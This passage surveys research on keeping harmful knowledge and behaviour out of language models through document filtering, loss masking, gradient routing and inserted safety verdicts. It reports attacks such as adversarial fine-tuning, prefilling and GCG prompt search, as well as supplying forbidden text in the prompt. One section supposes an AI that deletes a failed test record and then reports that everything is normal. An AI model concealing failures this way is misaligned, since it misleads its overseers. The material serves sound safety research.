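*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested document filtering at a larger scale and on a more realistic subject, knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Rathi and Radford report that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than models with the best safeguards added after training. Marosi and Antal report that the attack used 300 million tokens, equal to about 0.055% of the pretraining data.

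That sounds very different from the medical experiments, in which Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering in a billion-parameter model. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as undoing the filtering. The medical attacks stop when the model predicts PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model trained on web pages does. A fine-tuned model can get partway there by learning the standard headings and stock phrases of medical papers, without learning much medicine. Regaining the ability to answer hard questions about weapons should take longer. The model's size and the filter's thoroughness may also matter.

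A bigger attack might also have succeeded. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had filtered 97% of the material on the programming language Rust, then continued training on unfiltered text. Before this further training, 18% of the model's attempts at Rust functions compiled, compared with 45% for a model that had seen everything. After further training equal to 13% of the model's training tokens, the rates were 37% and 41%. The unfiltered text was ordinary web text with very little Rust in it, and a focused attacker would use far less text. But the result suggests that a model that withstands a small amount of further training may well not withstand a much larger amount.

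No one appears to have tested masking on weapons text at this scale. In the medical study, masking resisted fine-tuning for longer than document filtering did, but the models were a quarter of the size and the result was on the PubMed measure.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model. According to Rathi and Radford, *Deep Ignorance* showed that document filtering doesn't protect against someone who puts the missing information in the prompt, while safeguards added after training do. Filtering keeps knowledge out of the model's weights, but the model can still read a passage and reason about it. A model connected to a search engine could find the passage itself.

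Masking may be weaker than removal against an attacker who gives the model a textbook chapter on the forbidden subject. A masked model was trained to use passages on that subject to predict the words that followed, which is close to what the attacker would ask of it. A model trained with removal has seen only placeholders where the key words should be. A simple test would be to give both models a medical passage and ask questions about it, but Rathi and Radford don't report one.

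They also warn that larger models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in the prompt, so filtering could eventually stop becoming more effective as models grow. They propose combining filtering with other safeguards. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length about the forbidden task, which would give a classifier monitoring that reasoning more evidence.

### Giving harmful text its own part of the network

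Gradient routing is an alternative that lets the model learn the harmful text but controls where in the network it does so. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The developer reserves part of the network before training. When the model trains on text labelled harmful, the developer sets the gradient to zero outside that part, so that only the reserved part changes. After training, the developer deletes that part, ideally along with the harmful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking.

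Unlike loss masking, gradient routing keeps the loss on harmful tokens but stops it from updating most of the parameters.

The main attraction of gradient routing is that it might cope better with imperfect labels. Under loss masking, a harmful passage that the classifier misses still trains the whole model. Under gradient routing, if the model already uses the part reserved for that subject to handle it, much of what the model learns from the missed passage may end up there too. Rathi and Radford describe this as promising in principle and present gradient routing as a direction for future work on making models organise themselves by capability. A developer could also keep one copy of the model with the reserved part intact for trusted users, whereas filtering or masking would require a second model or further training.

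Neither Rathi and Radford nor Glarou and Jaggi included gradient routing in their recovery tests, and Glarou and Jaggi list selective gradient masking as a comparison still to make. Gradient routing works only if deleting part of the model removes everything relevant. As with masking, anything the model learns about the subject from ordinary text goes into the parts that remain.

### Could toxicity come back too?

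Wang and colleagues gave their masked Reddit models ordinary instruction tuning but did not test whether fine-tuning could bring back the masked material. It isn't clear whether anyone has tested this since.

Toxicity would probably return quickly under a deliberate attack. Most of the words in an insult appear in retained text, and the masked models had become better at recognising toxic comments than the models trained to write them. But anyone can deliberately make any model abusive, so accidental return is more worrying and a more relevant test for a developer who wants to change a model's disposition. A company might fine-tune a masked model on its customer service logs, some of which contain angry exchanges, and the model might become much ruder than a model that had never read the Reddit comments would after the same fine-tuning.

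## What does the model still know about the masked subject?

A masked model that scores at chance on medical exams lacks a good working knowledge of medicine, but it may still know something about the subject. It might recognise a medical question that it can't answer, or know facts about a thing it never names. Researchers have looked for both, starting with invented authors.

### Facts about people the model rarely names

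Wang and colleagues studied a harmless version of the copyright problem, in which a developer wants a model to be familiar with a protected work without reproducing it. They used TOFU, a public set of questions and answers about fictional authors who could not have appeared in OLMo 1B's pretraining data. They fine-tuned three versions of the model on the answers alone, for three passes. The first used the ordinary loss on the whole answers, the second masked the authors' names, and the third penalised the names with the unlikelihood loss.

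They then asked each model the questions. An answer counted as using a name if it contained the first or last name of any invented author. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was fully correct and whether it contained any correct information that wasn't in the question. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three runs.

| Fine-tuning | Answers that use a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
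|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss on the whole answer | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The masked model almost stopped using the names, but its gain in fully correct answers was about 70% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Asked what the author Roshni Rahman is best known for, the model without fine-tuning guessed that she was an actress and producer. The masked model correctly answered, "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit".

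The model was trained with the ordinary loss to predict "Chick Lit" after reading "Roshni Rahman". The genre can't be inferred from the name, so the model had to store the link, much as models in the canary study stored the codes that their input hid. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that results on codes may not carry over to abstract facts about a person, but the model did store such facts here.

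Masking still lowered the share of fully correct answers, from 28.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 20.8%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference that often contains the author's name and may have marked down some answers that left the name out. Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against their own judgments on only 15 answers, all from the model trained with the ordinary loss.

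### Why the names turn into pronouns

The untrained model often used names it copied from the question. The masked model mostly wrote "he" or "she", or left out the subject. Wang and colleagues conclude that no longer training a model to write certain tokens is enough to make it less likely to write them. That can't be true in general, because old habits can survive masking. Something in the retained text must have replaced the habit of copying names.

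The reference answers themselves probably caused the model to switch from names to pronouns. The answer about Roshni Rahman opens with her name and starts its next sentence with "Her books". Masking the name removes the loss on the opening words, but the model still trains on "Her". Across the whole set, the unmasked text therefore favours pronouns and other openings over names. The untrained model already began its wrong answer about Rahman with "She", so the switch didn't require learning anything new.

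Part of the change would have happened without a mask. The model fine-tuned with the ordinary loss was trained to write the names, yet it used them less than the model did before fine-tuning, although its rate varied by about 9 points either way between runs. Learning the style of the answers seems to have weakened the model's tendency to copy the name from the question, and masking then caused most of the drop.

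A low rate of name use doesn't show that the model has forgotten the names or never learned them. In the paper's printed examples, the question contains the name, so the model can write it without remembering it. Masking changed the model's tendency to use the names. A researcher could test whether the weights store the names by describing an author and asking who it is, but Wang and colleagues report no separate score for such questions. The masked model would probably do badly on them, because it was trained only to go from name to fact.

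In the TOFU experiment, the mask covered a label and left the facts about it in the loss. A developer who wants to withhold a harmful subject tries to mask the facts as well, so the 20.8% result shows the risk of masking only the telltale words.

### Telling medicine from everything else

In the medical experiments, the classifier was meant to catch whole phrases, so the models had far fewer facts left to learn. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model's activations to test whether the models could at least tell medical tokens from other tokens. They used about 2 million labelled tokens and tried every layer. Small models trained with masking or removal did worse than unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models grew, and overall the filtered models were only marginally worse.

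This is a weak form of knowledge, because a model has to represent the word it has just read whether or not it understands it. According to Yuan and colleagues, later work by Kosireddy and Lucas found that the identity of a masked token stays encoded in the model's hidden states. A probe trained on 2 million labelled tokens can therefore learn some of the medical vocabulary from the labels. It has at most about 2,000 weights for a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, so it can't learn a complete word list, but the result may still overstate what the model knows. A probe on a network with random weights would show by how much. Rathi and Radford compared their models with an unfiltered one and with the classifier they had used as the filter, but neither comparison measures this.

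They also trained probes on a harder distinction, between neurology and infectious disease papers from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. Probes on the filtered models separated either branch from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model did. But when separating the two branches from each other, probes on the models trained with masking or removal did substantially worse than probes on either the unfiltered model or the model trained with document filtering. The better result for document filtering makes sense, since many medical passages get past that filter and still count toward the training loss.

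The test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. At that size, the token-filtered models were also behind on the easier distinction, but larger ones caught up. Larger models may catch up on this distinction too, though nobody has reported testing them on it.

One sample answer suggests that the confusion persists in larger models. The researchers asked their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, how doctors treat an arterial thrombus, which is a blood clot in an artery. The masked model called it "a type of infection that affects the heart and liver" and recommended medications for the underlying cause. It connected the question to medicine, and even to the heart, but mistook a clot for an infection. A single answer is weak evidence, but this is the kind of mistake one would expect given the probe results on the small models.

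### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

A developer who keeps a subject out of a model will usually also want the model to decline questions about it, because confident wrong answers about a subject such as botulism are harmful too. A filtered model might do this badly, since it would have to recognise a subject it knows almost nothing about.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests as usual. The medical questions came from HealthSearchQA, a set of common health searches, and the ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and counted refusals on held-out questions from both sets. They then ran a variant in which the model refused with a single special token instead of a sentence.

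| Pretraining | Refusing in a sentence | Refusing with a single token |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | twice the unfiltered model's rate on medical questions, no notable rise on ordinary ones | substantially above the unfiltered model |
| Loss masking | slightly below the unfiltered model on medical questions, no notable refusals on ordinary ones | level with the unfiltered model |
| Document filtering | refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions | slightly below the unfiltered model, few refusals on ordinary requests |

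Masking did no harm here, but it brought no advantage over training on everything, so the paper's claim that token-level filtering makes a model easier to control rests on its results for removal.

Document filtering did badly in the sentence version, perhaps because the model had still seen a moderate amount of medicine. The unfiltered model can recognise a medical question because it knows medicine, and the model trained with removal can do so because the words are so strange to it. A model with moderate exposure has only a weaker form of each cue, so fine-tuning may teach it to refuse questions in general. This is a guess, and it deserves little weight because the spread of refusals to ordinary requests largely disappeared in the single-token version. The three seeds also varied only the fine-tuning, with one pretrained model of this size for each kind of filtering.

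### Less toxic text makes toxicity harder to recognise

These results look surprising given older findings on toxicity, where filtering the pretraining data made models worse at recognising what the filter had removed. The largest early study is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently curated text. For some models, they removed documents that Perspective API scored as toxic, at thresholds from lenient to strict. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic language on human-labelled datasets and compared the results.

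The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text and were also the worst at identifying toxicity. Fine-tuning on the identification task did not make up the difference. A model trained with an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, identified toxicity best on every dataset. Since the inverse filter also removes text, this result helps rule out the simplest explanation, that filtered models do worse merely because they have less text to learn from.

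The effects were fairly small where the paper gives numbers. Longpre and colleagues left the Common Crawl web pages out of another corpus. These pages made up about 27% of its text and included some of its most toxic. Scores for recognizing hate speech fell from 88.7 to 85.3 on one dataset and from 90.8 to 90.0 on another. Each model also came from a single pretraining run. They still advised developers to prioritize recognition over clean output during pretraining, arguing that later methods can curb toxic output.

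### Making toxicity easier to steer

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests that advice directly. The researchers pretrained OLMo 1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. They varied 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5% and trained two models at each level, with the ordinary loss on all the text. As that share rose, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity in ToxiGen, a collection of hate speech that is often implicit.

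Their explanation is geometric. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. For a concept whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

the largest overlap with any other concept's direction. If the overlap is 0.8, pushing the model's state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some unrelated concept. In a toy transformer with four dimensions and twelve features to represent, features that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as the researchers added examples of them.

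In the real models they measured this less directly, by training a probe on each attention head, one of the 16 parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. With 25% 4chan text, average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher. They emphasized the larger improvement in the best heads because steering uses those heads.

Steering here means shifting the activations of 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows Perspective scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from two collections, and the increase in the model's loss on general web text. Lower is better throughout.

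| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
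| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with even weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model at the same setting. Comparing the models at equal settings somewhat overstates this advantage, because medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more. At a similar loss, the advantage remains large on ToxiGen, where the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3 with weak steering. On RealToxicityPrompts it mostly disappears once the steering is stronger, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88.

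Ordinary post-training gives better evidence, since developers use it. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model had a toxicity score of 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0 at nearly the same loss. The gain was small after supervised fine-tuning, where the clean model scored 28.0 and the other 25.8. Toxicity after treatment began to rise again when the share of 4chan text went beyond 10% to 15%.

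The researchers also ran GCG, an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful responses, on 200 harmful requests. It succeeded on 38.5% of them against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the steered clean model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance. Without steering, it succeeded on at least 80% against both models.

None of these models was trained with a mask. In the Reddit study, training on masked toxic text improved the CivilComments probes, so it may well supply the clearer direction that steering needs without raising the model's starting toxicity as much. That would be a strong argument for masking, but apparently nobody has tried to steer a model trained this way.

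### Strange words and familiar words

Rathi and Radford argue that the two sets of findings don't conflict, because the tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic comments consist largely of words the model has seen often in harmless text. To recognise an insult, the model has to identify how someone is using those words, and it learns that from examples.

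Several results fit the idea that a filtered model recognises the missing subject by its strangeness. The model confuses neurology with infectious disease, and both are equally strange to it, so it couldn't use strangeness to distinguish them. Removal also beat masking on refusal, and removal leaves medical words strangest to the model. In the Reddit study, training on more harmless comments did not help a model recognise toxic ones.

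Other results fit this explanation less well. If strangeness were an easy cue, small filtered models should have separated medical tokens from other tokens at least as well as unfiltered models of the same size, but they did worse. Masking also gave no advantage in refusal training, although the masked model had never trained to predict most medical words. Perhaps a model treats a word as familiar once it has read it often enough, even with the loss on it switched off. In that case the explanation fits removal better than masking.

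A better test would use medical questions in everyday words. One of the sample questions asks how to tell a cold from Covid. The unfiltered model described sore throats and runny noses. The masked model took "cold" to mean the weather, and said Covid "is typically associated with temperatures below 0°C". The models trained with removal and with document filtering made the same mistake. If a model treats the question as one about temperature, only the word "Covid" could trigger a refusal.

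Researchers could check this with the data they already have by sorting the medical questions by how many specialist words they contain and comparing refusal rates. Toxic comments would allow the opposite check. A model that has seen little toxic text should find it easy to recognize a comment containing a slur that appears almost nowhere else, and hard to recognize a cruel remark in ordinary words. For a dangerous subject, the everyday questions are the main worry, since someone can ask about a poison by describing the plant it comes from instead of naming it. Refusal training that uses only technical questions probably wouldn't teach the model to refuse these.

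## What does the model learn from the text that follows a masked span?

A model learns from a masked span mostly through the words that follow it. Those words keep their ordinary loss, so training pushes the model to continue harmful text the way the original author or the next commenter did, whether that meant objecting or joining in. The method's central weakness is that a developer who masks only the harmful words doesn't control which of these responses the model learns.

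### Two replies to the same insult

Someone posts on a forum, "I tried to fix my boiler and flooded the kitchen." A second person writes, "Only a useless idiot touches a boiler." A classifier flags the second post, and the developer masks it from the loss. A third person then replies either "Ha, exactly what I thought" or "That's unkind, he was asking for help". A toxicity classifier normally wouldn't flag either reply, so both would still count toward the training loss.

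Suppose that after the first two comments, the model gives "Ha" a probability of 0.3 as the next word and "That's" a probability of 0.2. The gradients on the scores follow the earlier rule, and a negative gradient again means the optimiser raises the score.

| Thread | Gradient from the insult's own words | Gradient on "Ha" | Gradient on "That's" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult masked, reply approves | 0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
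| Insult masked, reply objects | 0 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

The mask works the same way in both threads, but the threads train the model to respond to an insult in opposite ways. The rest of the reply adds to the effect. People write "exactly what I thought" after a remark they agree with, so the model lowers its loss by treating the insult as such a remark.

This matters most for a chatbot. A masked model seldom writes an insult itself, but any user can type one, and the model learned from the forum how text usually continues after an insult. The toxicity test in the Reddit study would probably miss the problem, because Wang and colleagues prompted their models with sentence openings from the web and scored only the continuations. A reply like "Ha, exactly what I thought" would score close to zero on that test, even if it followed an insult.

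In other kinds of text, the model also learns from what follows a masked span. If the mask on a set of dangerous instructions stops before a sentence such as "Leave it overnight and strain it in the morning", the model learns that step. If an author quotes a false claim to refute it and only the claim is masked, the model learns the correction, which is what the developer would want.

### How people answer offensive comments

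Reddit users often agree with offensive comments. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had five crowd workers label each of 2,000 threads from 2019. Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of the replies to harmless ones. In an automated analysis of 5 million threads, the researchers also found that users were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with harmless ones. They suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment tend not to answer it. The 42% figure is rough, because they counted a reply as agreeing if as few as two of the five workers said it did, and the workers often disagreed.

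The masked loss is lowest when the model agrees with insults as often as the unmasked replies do. If the mask covered only the insults, that would be 42% of the time on these figures. But the annotators, who could read the whole thread, judged 91% of the agreeing replies to be offensive themselves. If a classifier masked exactly those replies, 62 of every 100 replies would remain, and about 4 of them (6%) would agree with the insult. A classifier that scores one sentence at a time will do worse, because a reply is often offensive only in what it endorses.

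DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit threads, and GPT-3 had both learned to agree with offensive comments almost twice as often as with harmless ones. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. As a result, only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's, but it still agreed more often with offensive comments. Filtering differs from masking, but this result suggests that a method aimed at offensive words can reduce a model's profanity without changing which comments it agrees with.

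Nobody seems to have run this test on a model trained with masked insults. Wang and colleagues masked every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001, which may have included some approving replies, so their models could be better than the Reddit figures suggest.

### Corrupting one role at a time

The corruption experiments of Yuan and colleagues give the most careful measurements of how a piece of text affects a model through the words after it. They write the training objective with two copies of the text, a context stream $c$ that the model reads and a target stream $y$ that it has to predict:

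$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} -\log p(y_i \mid c_{<i}).$$

Ordinary training uses the same text as the model's input and as the targets it learns to predict. The researchers replaced about a tenth of the words and put the replacements into the input, the targets, or both.

| Condition | What the model reads | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | original words | original words |
| Target only | original words | replacements |
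| Context only | replacements | original words |
| Both | replacements | replacements |
| Loss mask | replacements | original words, with no loss at the replaced positions |

Loss masking is thus close to the context-only condition, except that the model learns nothing from predicting the masked words, whereas in context-only training it still learns the correct word at each replaced position.

To make a plausible replacement, the researchers had a small language model rank the possible next words and drew one from ranks 10 to 50, keeping only whole words of at least four letters. They skipped the top ranks because these often contained the original word. They drew random replacements from the whole vocabulary. Neither method took into account the text after the replaced word.

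Plausible and random replacements raised the loss on clean held-out text by similar amounts when they entered both the context and the targets. The reversal described earlier appears only when the two streams are separated. On 19,531 held-out passages, the model with plausible replacements only as context did worse than the model with the same replacements only as targets in 95.1% of cases. With random replacements, the context-only model did better in 99.6%. The reversal also held in all three repeats of the SmolLM2 and Qwen3 runs at 1.7 billion parameters. It shrank when the researchers replaced only 3% of the words, and the difference in loss between the two kinds was 0.03 as targets and 0.01 as context.

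A further experiment explains the reversal. For the same 102 million positions, the researchers chose words in four combinations, fitting the preceding text well or badly and the next 16 tokens well or badly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model on each combination twice, once with the words as targets and once with them as context. Words that fitted the preceding text did less damage as targets, whether or not they fitted what followed. As context, they did slightly less damage if they also fitted what followed, and more damage if they did not. A likely reason is that a model can learn to ignore an obviously random word but cannot easily tell that a plausible one is misleading.

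### Generated text in front of human text

Text written by a language model is an extreme case of the plausible replacement, since the model picks each word to suit the words before it. Usually the model also writes the rest of the text to match, which hides any misfit. Yuan and colleagues exposed the misfit by having a frozen model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human document and then resuming the original.

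The generated words were easy to predict. With GPT-2-medium, their average loss was 3.5 under unrestricted sampling and 1.2 under greedy decoding. But they raised the loss on the first human word after them by 8.7 and 9.6 respectively, while random tokens, whose average loss was 13.6, raised it by only 6.4.

In training, generated text also did less damage than random tokens when the model had to predict it, and more when the model read it as context. Each gap was about 0.05 in a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters. Generated text still did less damage overall. When GPT-2-medium models both read and predicted the replaced stretches, the damage was 0.009 for generated text and 0.028 for random tokens.

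When developers rewrite a harmful span instead of masking it, the rewrite should also cover the reply that follows. If a language model replaces the boiler insult with "It's worth calling a plumber for this" but the human reply "Ha, exactly what I thought" stays, the reply no longer fits the text before it.

### A loss mask and an input flag on the same words

Yuan and colleagues then tested what a developer can do after finding the bad words. They took the text with plausible replacements and gave two methods the exact positions of every replaced word, so the labels were perfect. The loss mask dropped the loss at those positions. The other method, a reliability flag, kept every loss and added a signal to the input:

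$$h_i^{(0)} = e(z_i) + s\,r_{m_i},$$

where $e(z_i)$ is the ordinary embedding of the observed token, $m_i$ is 1 for a replaced token and 0 otherwise, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are two learned vectors, and $s$ (0.5 here) sets their strength. A model predicts a token before reading it, so the flag on a token affects only the predictions after it. In the paper's printed example, the wrong word "lead" appears in "My Tasks will lead you to the tasks". The mask stops the model from learning to write "lead" there, while the flag lets it treat "lead" with suspicion when predicting "you to the tasks".

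They scored each method by the share of the damage it undid:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{V_{\text{noisy}} - V_{\text{method}}}{V_{\text{noisy}} - V_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $V$ is the loss on clean held-out text.

| Method | GPT-2-large, 1 billion tokens | SmolLM2 1.7B, 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag | 39% | 41% |

Masking recovered nothing, and on GPT-2 it left the model slightly worse than no treatment. The masked GPT-2 model beat the untreated one on 17% of held-out passages, while the flagged model beat it on 97%. Flagging randomly chosen positions at the same rate recovered −1%, so the benefit came from marking the wrong words, not from the extra vectors.

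The comparison is somewhat unfair to masking. Plausible replacements do more damage as context than as targets, so masking, which acts only on targets, can prevent little of the damage. The mask also removed about a tenth of the model's targets. The researchers did not test masking on random replacements, where it would probably have done better.

### From wrong words to harmful words

Part of this result applies directly to harmful text. Even a perfect classifier for harmful spans can't by itself change what the model learns from reading a masked passage. To change that, a developer has to alter the input or the text that follows the passage.

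Neither the size nor the direction of the effect carries over to harmful text. The wrong words did damage because they didn't fit the text after them, which someone had written without them. A reply to an insult does fit, because the person replying had read the insult. Masked insults might therefore do no damage by the researchers' measure, since a model that knows how people respond to insults predicts ordinary forum text better, even though that knowledge is the problem when the masked text is harmful.

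We can likewise infer little from the 40% recovery about how many approving replies a flag would prevent. In the tests, the researchers used clean text and correctly marked every token as reliable. A user's insult would also be marked as reliable, a combination the model would rarely have seen in training. It is hard to predict whether the model would then agree with the insult.

### Facts that no retained sentence states

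A model can also learn the content of a masked or deleted sentence from other sentences that depend on it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on questions such as how far "City 50337" is from Sydney, with answers based on the real location of Paris. They did the same for four other cities, used only comparison cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and added noise to the distances. No training example gave a hidden city's real name.

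Each model trained on 5,045 examples per hidden city. When asked afterwards which city the code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also put 57% of their probability on the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the trained models had evidently worked out the location during training.

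This experiment used a form of loss masking, because Treutlein and colleagues trained only on the model's answers. In the example they print, the code name appears in the user's question, so the model read the name without a loss on it and was trained to predict only the distance. It still learned what the name meant. A model can learn the meaning of a masked term in the same way if the unmasked words around it depend on that meaning.

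The researchers didn't think models of the time could do this with dangerous knowledge, which would take much more complicated inference. Performance varied a lot between runs and prompts, and the researchers designed the training sets for the experiment. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and current models are far more capable than either.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found something similar when pretraining from scratch. They built a world of invented drugs and outcomes, in which the only harmful content was text that started from a dangerous outcome and named a drug that causes it. Text that started from a drug and named its dangerous side effect counted as harmless. They trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models,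 either by writing the opening of the answer for them or by fine-tuning them on harmless questions.

| Pretraining text | Correct harmful answers, opening supplied | Correct harmful answers, after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |

The models could answer because they had read about the side effects and had learned from harmless drugs how to reverse a statement. Deleting the side effects as well brought the success of both attacks close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%, partly because the test included questions about side effects.

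A retained reply in the forum thread that condemns a dangerous claim may repeat the claim and so teach it, just as a rewritten warning that an outcome is dangerous to cause still names the drug. An objection helps a developer who wants to change the model's disposition, but it can undermine the goal of one who wants to withhold a capability.

Masking might lead to less of this inference than deletion does. The canary study suggests that a model needn't work out a fact that it can copy from a masked sentence. But hints in other documents, where the fact doesn't appear, would still train the model to store it. No study has compared the two methods.

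### Masked stories about misaligned AI

Suppose a story describes an AI system that deletes the record of a failed test, and a classifier masks that sentence. The story continues, "Its next report said that everything was normal." Few classifiers would flag this sentence because it is polite and unremarkable, but a model trained on it learns to follow a hidden failure with a reassuring report, which is the misconduct the developer wanted to keep out. The unmasked text does more than hint at the misconduct, because it includes the AI system's false report.

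Descriptions can also affect behaviour without any example to copy. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin answers in German". They then prompted the model with a question and the chatbot's name. Repeating one description 300 times had essentially no effect. With 300 different phrasings of each description, the model behaved as described in an average of 17% of tests across seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to connect two facts from different documents, the best model behaved as described in 9% of tests. Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and Llama families.

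These rates are low, but a later experiment in the paper shows that they may be enough to matter in later training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write film reviews, with rewards for positive tone and a much larger reward for answering in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that had earlier read about Pangolin discovered the larger reward and gave 88% of its answers in German after 500 training steps. A model that hadn't read about Pangolin never discovered it. A behavior that a model has only read about can therefore stay unused until later training rewards it, which is a reason to worry about stories of AI systems that cheat.

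Berglund and colleagues computed the loss on their descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how masked descriptions would affect a model. If the unmasked sentences in a partly masked story repeatedly mention the AI system's conduct, they might have the same effect as the 300 phrasings. A developer who masks such material would do better to mask whole documents about misconduct, or at least everything the AI system says in them.

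### Choosing what comes next

The simplest remedy is to mask the reply too. But this removes the benefit of masking, because the model learns nothing from a masked span unless some of the text after it is left unmasked.

A developer could instead mask the approving replies and keep the objections. Training would then favour objecting, since the loss would cover only the replies that remain. Separating approval from objection is harder than spotting insults. When Baheti and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a reply agreed with the preceding comment, the best one scored 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though a current language model would surely do better. The replies may not all need to object. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, along with unattributed statements that agreed with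 one source 75% of the time. For chatbots without such statements, the model gave that source's description in 92% of cases.

Another approach keeps the harmful opening and writes a better continuation. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split pretraining documents into 128-token pieces and had an already trained language model rewrite the unsafe pieces, leaving the text before them unchanged. The model in training reads the unsafe opening and learns the safe continuation, so at that step the opening acts like a masked span. As training goes on, the already trained model also judges continuations written by the model in training, and reinforcement learning favours the better ones. Compared with ordinary pretraining, safety improved by 18.5% in continued pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 14.4% in a model trained from scratch.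 These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the rewritten continuations contributed.

By contrast, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrite harmful text so that every sentence is safe on its own. This avoids a mismatch between a rewritten span and an old reply, but the model then gets no practice at responding to the harmful original. Tan and colleagues give this lack of practice as their reason for rewriting only the continuation.

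### Safety verdicts inserted into pretraining text

Li and colleagues' method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, leaves the original text unchanged and adds a short verdict after each segment of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels the segment as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence, and the method inserts this label between two markers. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe verdict. The rest of the original text still comes after it, but a model that has learned the pattern will stop generating at that marker. The model therefore learns to write a judgement immediately after harmful text, whatever came next in the original.

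The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned on conversations, with or without verdicts at each stage. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models complied with, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. The other columns show results for GCG, the automated prompt search, on two sets of requests.

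| Where the verdicts were added | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, and verdicts in pretraining cut what was left by roughly half or more. Before fine-tuning, the model trained with verdicts complied with 2.9% of harmful text openings, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary model. But verdicts in pretraining alone did nothing for the finished chatbot. Fine-tuning on conversations without verdicts seems to have removed their benefit. A model that learns to object from forum threads may lose that habit just as easily.

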